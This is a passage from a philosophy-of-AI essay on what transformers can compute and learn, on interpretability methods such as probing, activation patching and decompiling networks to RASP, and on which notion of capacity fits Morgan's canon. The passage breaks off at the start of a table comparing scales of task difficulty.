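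| Yu Huang and colleagues | Grows with the chain | Gradient descent learns to track permutations, up to the number of names |

The theorem about gradient descent has its own assumptions: most of the attention weights are fixed at zero, the network's outputs are capped, and the two parts are trained in a set order. Language models learn under none of these conditions, so the theorem is best read as proof that gradient descent can find such a solution in at least one setting.

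### Limits that survive pretraining

Most of these experiments train small networks from scratch, whereas language models are first pretrained on enormous amounts of text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining removes the limits that C-RASP predicts, using copying tasks and retrieval tasks, in which a model finds a given symbol in a string and reports its neighbour. Both abilities matter for written reasoning, because a model has to find information in its own transcript and copy it into later steps.

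According to the theory, direction should make no difference, and both tasks should extend to longer inputs when no symbol repeats. When symbols do repeat, finding the first occurrence should still extend, but finding the last occurrence and copying should not.

Four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion weights did not match this pattern when given only a few examples in the prompt. They were consistently better at reporting the symbol to the right than the one to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. They copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even when symbols repeated, but were poor at finding the first occurrence, which the theory classes as easy. Pretraining had evidently strengthened the skills most useful for ordinary text.

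The predicted difficulty with copying reappeared in longer texts. The researchers had models copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. In near-perfect copies, almost all the errors started after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. A model that copies by finding the previous match can continue from the wrong place after such a token.

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on inputs of up to 100 symbols, and the difference between left and right largely disappeared. On inputs of 101 to 200 symbols, accuracy remained perfect for every task with a C-RASP program and fell for every task without one. This is good evidence that pretraining alone does not remove the limits, but it comes from one fairly small model. They doubt whether the limits would matter for larger models whose training already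 covers very long texts.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a different argument for a limit on copying. It predicts that every transformer has some length beyond which it cannot produce most strings, whatever the prompt, and so cannot copy them.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent language models can run with or without written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared directly using the same weights. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many swaps of four objects a model can follow before its usual answer is wrong. Among 13 models tested in both modes, reasoning increased this number in 12, by a median factor of 4.6. For counting, the median factor was only 1.07.

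The difference between tracking and counting roughly fits the theory, since attention can count in one pass but tracking order requires a sequence of updates. But the limits of TC0 cannot fully explain the difference, because TC0 circuits can track four objects. Beyond their limits, the models failed to update the state and were right about 20 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They could still read the instructions, since they correctly reported the last swap in 89 per cent of the tests and correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions that supplied the current state.

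Reasoning does not remove such failures. *EnvSimBench* (2026) uses language models to simulate an environment that responds to actions. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the environment's configuration after each action with reasoning on. They were correct at least 99 per cent of the time when the action left the configuration unchanged, but only 19 to 25 per cent when the action changed it.

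Writing out intermediate steps can make results worse. On the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), with one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it. *SyntaxBench* attributes the drop to the extra text interfering with tasks the model can already do almost perfectly.

These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which prove major open theorems. The mathematical results in this area are compatible with that success, because they are asymptotic limits on guarantees and don't limit what a model can do at the lengths people use. A real model has a finite context window, the most text it can read at once, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a vocabulary with half as many signposts as the window has positions would be enough to label everything in it. Failure to generalize from short chains also matters less when training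 includes long ones.

### Where the system ends

A claim about what a language model can do may refer to its weights alone, to the weights together with the text they produce, or to a larger system that includes other programs. The weights alone turn a text into a prediction of the next token, and a single prediction is subject to the TC0 bound. Adding the text produced so far gives the system a memory and as many passes as its token budget allows. The software that feeds tokens back does none of the reasoning, so it seems fair to credit the weights with the steps, much as we credit a person who does long multiplication on paper. But a person who can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper may not be able to do it mentally, and reporting one ability as the other would be misleading.

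Tools are a harder case. A model that writes a short program to count the 1s in a string can solve PARITY at lengths where its own passes would fail, but the computer that runs the program does the counting. Veitsman and colleagues similarly recommend giving the model a copy-and-paste program to call for exact copying. Once a system includes a general-purpose computer, we can learn almost nothing about the network from the system's expressive capacity, because even a very simple network can be part of a Turing-complete system. The network contributes by choosing a suitable tool, giving it the right input and using the result.

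The person who prepares the input can also help the model. In the code test, writing a comment such as "1 -> 0" required knowing the variable's previous value, so the comments already contained the results of many lookups. The theorem about signposts also assumes that the input's positions are already labelled, but numbering positions is trivial, whereas keeping track of earlier values is part of the task.

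Any ranking of models therefore has to specify what counts as part of the system and how many tokens it may write. As the tests of swaps and characters show, written steps can improve a model's results on one task and worsen them on another, so no single level of ability describes the model both with and without them. A log can show whether a tool ran for a particular answer and what it returned. The written steps are weaker evidence of how the model reached the answer, because the network might work it out within its layers and write steps that had no influence on it.

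## Inspecting the algorithm a trained network runs

Testing can establish which function a network computes without revealing how the network computes it. For example, addition on a dial with 59 positions, where 58 + 3 gives 2, has only 3,481 possible questions, so a researcher can ask them all. Two networks that get every one right can't be told apart by their answers. Tests can sometimes identify the function even when the inputs are unlimited. The threshold theorem of Henry and colleagues implies that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on every string, though they could still reach their answers in different ways.

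Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that tests borrowed from psychology rely on assumptions about how people arrive at their answers, and that those assumptions may be false for a language model. They cite a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs, and another in which small changes to the stories made performance much worse, although the reasoning required was the same. A system can also have a capacity and still fail a test for some unrelated reason. Only evidence from inside the network bears directly on how it produced a particular answer.

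### Two ways to add on a dial

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on the 59-position dial and found two methods, both with perfect accuracy. Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers instead of 59, neighbours would be 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face.

The Clock method adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre it lies on. All pairs with the same sum share a line, as these three pairs with the sum 1 show.

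| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

Directions of 15 and 195 degrees are opposite ends of one line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre. The sums 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, for example, have different answers but the same midpoint. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

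A network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. The Pizza and Clock methods give the same answers but different scores. Under the Pizza method, the right answer's score falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, while under the Clock method the distance between them doesn't affect it. For each circle in one network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

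The architecture affected which method a network learned. The Clock method requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which the small network at each position can compute. As the researchers replaced more of the learned attention with equal weights, the networks they trained shifted from learning the Clock method to learning the Pizza method.

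*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are two algorithms. The researchers re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouping all the neurons that used the same circle instead of studying them one at a time. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, each group's activity formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle would produce. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. However, a different kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first, formed a doughnut shape.

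McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They accept that the detailed calculations may differ but see them as versions of one algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the groups together leave only one. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. They compare the differing calculations to two programmers' versions of the same search procedure, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue.

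Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Anyone who claims that the networks use different processes has to say at what level of detail the processes differ.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can inspect a network's internal workings and change them while it runs. For each input, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In probing, researchers train a small separate model to predict some quantity from these activations, such as the current order of the cups in the swapping task. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

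A network may not use the information that someone can decode from it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on an original input and on an altered one that should give a different answer. They then repeat the altered run, but overwrite some of its activations with those from the original run. If the original answer returns, those activations matter. Let LD be the logarithm of how many times more probable the network makes the original answer than the altered one. The share of the original answer restored is

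$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

If LD is 4 in the original run, −4 in the altered run and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75 per cent.

### Two ways to track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, applied probing and patching to the permutation task. They trained language models, most of them already pretrained on ordinary text, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Before inspecting the models, they listed algorithms a transformer might use and worked out what probing and patching should show for each.

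In each layer, a step-by-step algorithm would apply one more rearrangement, while the pairing method would double the number of rearrangements combined. After three layers, a probe should therefore find the correct order at only about three positions if the network works step by step, but at eight if it works by pairing.

Some models matched the pairing method, and the others matched a variant that first works out the parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, 60 out of 120 for five objects, and pairing then identifies the correct order among those left. In the models that matched this variant, a probe could read the parity from early layers, and some attention heads concentrated on the rearrangements that consist of an odd number of swaps. The researchers found no evidence of the step-by-step method in any model.

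Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could end up in different groups. Both kinds became accurate on inputs of the training length, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond some longer length. The pairing models generally stayed accurate on longer inputs than the parity-first models did. When a parity-first model began to get the order wrong, it usually kept getting the parity right for a while.

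Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned. When they first trained a model to predict only the parity, it then learned the parity-first method, even if it belonged to a family of pretrained models that otherwise tended to learn pairing.

Probing and patching always agreed on which group a model belonged to, which is good evidence that similar behaviour within the tested range can come from different processes. The researchers caution that matching the predictions is necessary but not sufficient for running the algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably messier.

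### Where shortcuts break

The pairing method is an example of what Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a shortcut. Imitating an automaton one symbol at a time takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, but a shortcut computes the same states with far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that a fixed depth is enough for many automata.

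They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to report the state after every symbol in strings of length 100. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. Memorization cannot explain this, because there are more than $10^{30}$ binary strings of that length and the networks trained on at most a million.

For PARITY, a shortcut that counts the 1s and looks up the answer should fail on counts that are rare in training. In a random string of 100 bits, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 more than 99 per cent of the time. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, and the errors came at unusual counts. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers trained to write down each state and attend mostly to recent symbols.

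The researchers used a hypothesis about the process to choose which inputs to try, and the errors then supported that hypothesis. The support is indirect, because other methods might fail on the same strings. Liu and colleagues found attention patterns that fit one of the constructions in their proofs, for an automaton that moves left and right along a row of cells. However, they could interpret only a few simple models, and they do not claim that trained networks use these constructions.

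### When does a network implement an algorithm?

All these studies compare a network with a candidate algorithm, so they need a standard for what counts as a match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose one. They treat the network and the algorithm as two systems of causes and effects, linked by a translation from the states of one to the states of the other. The network implements the algorithm if changing the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

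$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is the change. The function $\tau$ translates states, and $\omega$ translates changes.

One example algorithm takes four bits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if both checks have the same result. A small network for this task has two units that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero if the first two bits match, and one is positive otherwise, so together they represent the first check. Two more units represent the second check in the same way.

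For 1101, the first check succeeds and the second fails, so the answer is "no". Suppose we overwrite the second pair of units with their values from a run on 1100, where the last two bits match. In the algorithm, the corresponding change makes the second check succeed, so the answer becomes "yes". The network's answer also changes to "yes", although its input is still 1101.

A sufficiently flexible translation can make this standard too easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the first. It checks whether the first two bits match, then computes the final answer directly from all four bits. It never stores the result of checking the last two bits. But we can define a new variable that is "yes" whenever the first check and the final answer agree. This variable always equals the missing check, so the translation turns the second circuit into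 the first.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted translations, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. Roughly, if the activations still contain all the information in the input, a complicated enough translation can itself carry out the algorithm. Philosophers had raised a similar objection to early theories of when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation.

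One reply is to restrict the translation, as Geiger and colleagues do by defining a stricter match in which each variable of the algorithm has its own separate set of units. This rules out the trick with the second circuit, because the new variable uses a value that already represents the first check. But the restriction may be too strict for trained networks. In the parity-first models for three objects, the activations for the six possible orders form a triangular prism. One direction gives the parity and the other two give the rest of the order, but the same units can contribute to all three. A translation for these models has to allow combinations of units, though simple weighted sums may be enough.

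Geiger and colleagues also argue that such questions are best approached through generalization and prediction. If a translation itself performs the algorithm's computation, we have little reason to expect it to predict how the network will behave on new kinds of input. The parity-first account does better by this standard because it explains why those models still get the parity right when they start to get the order wrong.

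### Turning networks into programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract an algorithm from a network's weights instead of starting with a candidate algorithm. They first rewrite the transformer as a program, in a language related to C-RASP, whose variables mostly represent symbols and positions. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization. The program has separate lines for each route that information can take through the layers, so it has 56 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

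The researchers then remove every line that has little effect on the output. Where possible, they replace the learned numbers in the remaining lines with simple operations, such as "find the positions with the same symbol". They count the program as a success if it gives the same output as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs of up to 150 symbols. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols.

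The 56-line and 16-million-line programs came from networks trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Both shrank to the same three lines, which count the symbols and choose the most common. A network that copied strings without repeated symbols yielded the method that Zhou and colleagues had predicted. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets and allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are open.

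*Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also studies bracket languages of this kind, and shows that inspecting single components of a network can be misleading. Decompilation partly addresses this concern because it evaluates each component by its effect on the whole network's output. In the extracted programs, attention weights opening and closing brackets equally at depth four but differently at depths two and twelve, where the later steps are also more complicated. Someone who looked only at the attention weights might not realize that all three networks use variants of one algorithm.

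Huang and colleagues kept the network that did best on long inputs for each task, and the table gives the results for these networks.

| | Tasks where the network handled longer inputs | Programs recovered | Tasks where it did not | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Networks that generalize are therefore much more likely to yield a short program. Most of the others yielded no short program at all, so the study does not show that they run longer programs of the same sort. They may behave erratically on long inputs, which would be hard for any short program to match. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and looked for short programs that matched them at the training lengths alone. This worked for three. The other three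 solved the task at those lengths in a way the method could not simplify.

The pattern has exceptions, so a short program is neither necessary nor sufficient for length generalization. The method failed on five formal languages even though the networks had generalized to longer strings. One of these was the task about the last symbol other than 2, which transformers had failed in the earlier test of C-RASP. In a separate comparison of ten seeds per task, two networks yielded programs for a version of MAJORITY with three interleaved strings, but none of the ten handled long inputs well.

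Comparing seeds also bears on when two networks count as running the same algorithm. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different patterns of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program.

A recovered program can give a different output from its network on up to one input in ten, and it does not explain what the network did on those inputs. When the method fails to recover a program, the cause may be the network's complexity or the method's own assumptions, especially the one about layer normalization. The method applies only to small transformers that are each trained on one task and use one type of position encoding.

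Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training data are so varied. The model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found attention heads in language models that work like the copying program: they look up an earlier occurrence of a symbol and retrieve the symbol that followed it. Li, Guo and Andreas studied pretrained language models, but only after training them further on an artificial task. They leave open whether such models use the same mechanisms to follow a situation described in ordinary language.

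## Which capacity corresponds to an exercised faculty

Morgan's canon assumes that having a faculty is different from using it. Aristotle had already drawn this distinction in *On the Soul*, where he describes three senses in which a person can be "a knower". Every human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are a kind of being that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because she can use that knowledge at will if nothing outside her prevents it. Someone who is now recognizing a particular letter A is using her knowledge, which Aristotle counts as knowing in the fullest sense.

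Instruction takes a person from being able to learn grammar to having learned it. Bowin calls this change a "first transition" in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*. Using what one has learned is not a change in the ordinary sense, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder. Neural networks fit this distinction well, since training changes the weights and answering a question does not. Learned capacity therefore corresponds fairly closely to having learned grammar, except that a person can decide to use her knowledge, while a network needs an input.

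Expressive capacity is a poorer match for being able to learn. It includes every function that some setting of the weights would compute, whereas Aristotle's human being can acquire grammar from a teacher. Being able to learn is closer to an architecture combined with a training procedure that works. "Exercise" is also narrower for Aristotle than "exercised process" is for a network, because he means the use of a general ability, while an exercised process can be any process that produces an output. A person who recognizes an A is using her knowledge of letters, but a network that accepts "(())" because it has stored that string isn't using any ability to match brackets.

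Aristotle's scheme leaves open which of these to compare when we apply Morgan's canon to a network, and there is little published argument about it. The writers whose work bears on the question were mostly asking something else, so connecting their views to the canon goes beyond what they claim. A good answer should at least handle three awkward cases:

- A transformer could compute PARITY with suitable weights, but training never finds them.
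- A network accepts "(())" because the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, without matching them.
- A language model has learned some grammar, but it does badly on a grammar test because of the way the test asks for answers.

### Comparing architectures

The case for architecture comes from biology. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose that animal minds passed through a few major transitions, each of which changed the nervous system's architecture. They use "architecture" to mean the basic operations, representations and memory available, and the routes by which information flows. A hydra has a diffuse net of nerves with no centre. A flatworm has a brain that passes information mostly one way, from senses to muscles. In an insect's brain, later stages also send information back to earlier ones. Vertebrates run several of these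 feedback loops in parallel, and humans can also represent and modify their own flow of information.

Biologists who rank minds by particular abilities, such as language or imagination, tend to choose the ones that make humans special. Ranking minds by architecture avoids this bias. Architecture can also explain many abilities at once. For example, feedback loops keep a signal active after its cause has gone, which lets an insect learn how events at different times are related. Architecture may also be the best evidence when there is little behaviour to study. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* proposes using it to anticipate what laboratory-grown brain tissue might become able to do.

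But Barron and colleagues' account shows why architecture is a poor match for an exercised faculty. They expect that animals on either side of a transition might have similar abilities and differ mainly in what their descendants could evolve. A new architecture may at first only let an animal do the old tasks more efficiently. So when two animals act alike, a difference in architecture need not mean that a higher faculty produced either action.

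Judging ability by architecture also works badly in the three cases. By that standard, the transformer that never learns PARITY can compute it, and so can an untrained copy with random weights. The standard does not distinguish a network that matches brackets from one of the same design that compares totals. It does count the language model as having grammatical ability despite the bad test, but it would count an untrained copy as having it too.

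There is a similar argument about human thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which philosophers call the systematicity of thought. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, to explain systematicity without merely using a network to build a system of symbols and rules. McLaughlin (2009) presents this challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. A network theory that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by building such a system is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

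Connectionists responded with networks that seemed to behave systematically, though according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it is generally unclear whether these networks met the challenge. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) argued that such demonstrations are not enough, because the same sort of network could equally well be unsystematic. Its ability to be systematic therefore does not explain why thought always is.

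Their reasoning also applies to PARITY. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built weights show that a transformer can compute PARITY, but the same architecture with other weights computes something else. If a trained transformer did learn PARITY, the existence of suitable weights would not explain why. A connectionist can reply that training supplies the missing explanation. Transformers reliably learn MAJORITY, for instance, and its low average sensitivity helps to explain why. It may also be unfair to demand that architecture alone guarantee systematicity, since a programmer could write a symbolic program that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". But neither reply shows that the existence of suitable weights explains what a transformer learns.

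Even experiments designed to show the importance of architecture measure what networks learn. *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024) proposes placing Barron and colleagues' transitions on the scale of machines that corresponds to the Chomsky hierarchy. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues trained networks with feedback (GRUs) and networks without it to tell grammatical from ungrammatical strings of 12 letters. The table gives their estimated accuracy in per cent on new strings, adjusted for network size.

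| Type of grammar | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, restricts which letters may be neighbours | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| Regular, requires counting in cycles | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| Context-free | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| Context-sensitive | 92.8 | 96.5 |

Feedback helped most on the context-sensitive grammars, as the theory of transitions would suggest. But both designs did worst on counting in cycles, which requires only a regular grammar. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that 12 letters were too few to reveal the cycles.

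The fixed length also made the context-sensitive grammars easier than they sound. The letter in position 1 determined which letters could appear in position 5, and the letter in position 5 determined which could appear in position 9. A network that processed five letters at a time could therefore judge a string by checking whether the first and last of the five were compatible. The researchers note that a finite automaton can use this strategy, so the level of a grammar doesn't establish the level of the process a network uses on it.

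### Comparing the power to learn

If being able to learn means having an architecture together with a training procedure that works, perhaps we should compare those combinations. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to how much knowledge a system starts with and how much experience it receives. A designer can produce almost any particular skill by supplying enough examples or building in the answers, so we learn nothing about a system's intelligence when it scores perfectly using a lookup table it was given.

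Morgan's own terms give this answer some support, since what he called "intelligence" was itself a power to acquire skills by learning from experience.

The power to learn gives a sensible result for PARITY, since a transformer that repeatedly fails to learn the task in training lacks the power to learn it under those conditions. It works less well for brackets, because two of Li and colleagues' networks could differ only in their seed and still learn different rules, and comparing their power to learn cannot distinguish them. It also doesn't help with the language model, which has already learned the grammar that the test fails to reveal.

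It is also unclear whether the power to learn belongs to the network itself. A dog learns with its own brain, but gradient descent is a separate program that usually stops before anyone uses the network. Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, but training gave them this ability to learn, so it is better classed as a learned capacity.

### Comparing what a model would do if it tried

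*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin) gives the most careful account of learned capacity. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions in which, across a range of questions, the model's output is correct if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The paper identifies a model by its architecture and weights, so an untrained network with the same architecture is a different model.

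Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if its output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. This test does not assume that models have intentions. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model following the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57" also answers the original question correctly, but it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. An evaluator should ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that are not attempts, and measure how often the rest are correct.

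Morgan's aims support comparing capacities of this kind, since he cared more about which faculties an animal has than which one it used on a given day. A capacity that persists across occasions is also more useful for prediction than a single episode.

In the PARITY case, flipping one bit should always change the answer, and rearranging the bits should never change it. A network that is only guessing fails this test, so it isn't trying to compute parity. Read literally, Harding and Sharadin's condition is true of a model that never tries, because it can never try and fail. They partly guard against this by advising caution about any ability that a model tries to use on only a narrow range of questions.

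The account also handles the bracket case. A network that compares the totals of opening and closing brackets accepts both "(())" and "())(", though only the first is matched. It was trying to compare totals, and it has that ability. Harding and Sharadin would still say it has the ability to recognize matched brackets in a setting where every incorrect string has unequal totals. They say something similar about an auctioneer's assistant who has memorized every vase in the auction house. He can detect forgeries there without having a general ability to detect them.

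Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss the grammar case, among others, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They use the linguists' distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. In work they describe, Hu and Frank tested language models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Hu and Frank asked a model to reply "1" or "2" to show which sentence was better, and they also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because judging sentences explicitly is an extra task beyond distinguishing correct from incorrect grammar.

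*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example with false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person believes something untrue. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than a wrong one. Both examples fit easily with Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires only success under some suitable conditions.

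That is less generous than it may seem, because the test for trying detects when a prompt supplies the answer. Someone could calculate the parity of each string and add "the answer is odd" or "the answer is even" to the prompt, and the model would then always be right. But if the evaluator changes the hint and leaves the string alone, a model that relies on the hint will change its answer even though the parity has not changed.

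Explaining every failure as a masked ability would make claims about abilities impossible to refute. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability in place. Their example is a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor counting.

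Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes. If it comes from elsewhere, the ability may be intact but masked. By that standard, the small transformers that fail on PARITY do not have a masked ability. They receive each bit separately, and no change to the test has revealed any success.

Learned capacity therefore gives reasonable results in all three cases, but it doesn't identify what produced a particular output. A network that can match brackets might still accept "(())" because it has stored that string. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and suggest evaluators may have to look inside the model.

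### Comparing the process that ran

The wording of the canon supports choosing the exercised process, because an action cannot result from an unused ability. This choice gives the distinction we want in the bracket case. If one network accepted "(())" by matching the brackets and another by comparing totals, they used different processes, whatever else they could do. In the PARITY case, no process for computing parity ran, so there is nothing to credit.

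The grammar case is harder. When a model answers a question about two sentences incorrectly, it may have distinguished them correctly in its early layers and lost the result before answering, or it may never have compared their grammar. Only inspecting the model could show which happened, and in either case the answer to this one question is poor evidence of what the model can do.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a network, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal calculation as many times as its users choose before it answers. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the network had the competence all along and lacked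 only the computing time. That seems fair as a claim about its weights, but the process that reaches the right answer did not finish when the network stopped after a few repetitions, so it cannot explain anything the network did in that case.

Several processes can also contribute to one output. Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer that was learning modular addition. It developed a general method while it still had memorized answers from its training examples, which interfered with that method until later training removed them. During that period, an output could come from both memory and calculation. The canon is worded as a choice between a higher faculty and a lower one, but the correct explanation here may need both.

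We also cannot identify a process without considering what the network would do on other occasions. On the input "(())", a unit with the value zero could represent a balance of zero, or it could be inactive. To find out which, researchers have to change the input or the unit and see what happens, as the standard of Geiger and colleagues requires. Calling the process "keeping a running balance" implies that it would respond correctly to other strings.

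The most defensible reading of the canon therefore combines the process with learned capacity. We compare the processes that might have produced an output, and a process counts as the exercise of a faculty only if it uses something the network can do reliably on a range of inputs. This reading fits Morgan's 1903 qualification, under which independent evidence of a capacity permits the higher interpretation but does not prove it.

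### Does a higher ability include the lower ones?

The argument Clatterbuck and Sober find in Morgan assumes that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one. Whether this assumption holds for networks depends on which capacity we compare.

Classes of expressive capacity often nest. Any type of machine that can be set up to recognize every context-free language can also be set up to recognize every regular one. Likewise, gates that can count and compare can do whatever simpler gates can. But this nesting applies to whole classes, so a particular machine set up to recognize Dyck-1 does not thereby recognize PARITY, even though another machine of the same type could.

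Once their size is limited, architectures also can't always be ordered so that each can do everything the previous one can. Small one-layer transformers have the advantage at index lookup, and small recurrent networks have it at certain bracket languages. Barron and colleagues make a similar point about animals, calling the transitions they describe "cumulative but not progressive" because each builds on earlier structures without making the animal better overall. A nematode, for example, can survive damage that would cripple an animal with a more complex nervous system.

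Learned abilities need not form a hierarchy in which each higher ability includes the lower ones. Transformers learn MAJORITY but not PARITY, while the best run of Butoi and colleagues' simple recurrent networks was perfect on PARITY and imperfect on MAJORITY. The transformer result might mean only that PARITY is the higher ability for a transformer, contrary to the Chomsky hierarchy, but no single ordering of the two tasks makes the higher ability include the lower one for both architectures.

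Processes nest when one method contains another as a step. The C-RASP program for Dyck-1 compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, so any network that runs this program also compares them. A network that repeatedly removes adjacent "()" pairs can do the same task without comparing totals. Even a network that does compare them may be unable to report the result. It rejects "())(", which has equal totals, so nobody could use its verdicts to find out whether the totals are equal.

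Without nesting, Morgan's argument is much weaker for networks, because it depends on the lower faculty being available wherever the higher one is. A network may have the higher ability but lack the lower one, and then the lower one cannot explain its success.

The argument also assumes that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage, which doesn't reliably hold in training either. Li and colleagues trained networks on strings that could all be classified by comparing totals, and some networks learned to match brackets even though doing so gave no advantage during training.

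There can still be good reasons to expect the simpler process. Transformers tend to learn functions with low average sensitivity, and those that succeed on long inputs often run short programs. These findings concern particular architectures and training procedures, and an evidentialist can take them into account without adopting a general rule favouring lower explanations.

### Looking for a single scale

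Even if we agree to compare processes, we need a way to rank them. Theorists use different scales, which don't even put three tasks in the same order.

| Scale | Order of PARITY, MAJORITY and tracking five cups |
|---|---|
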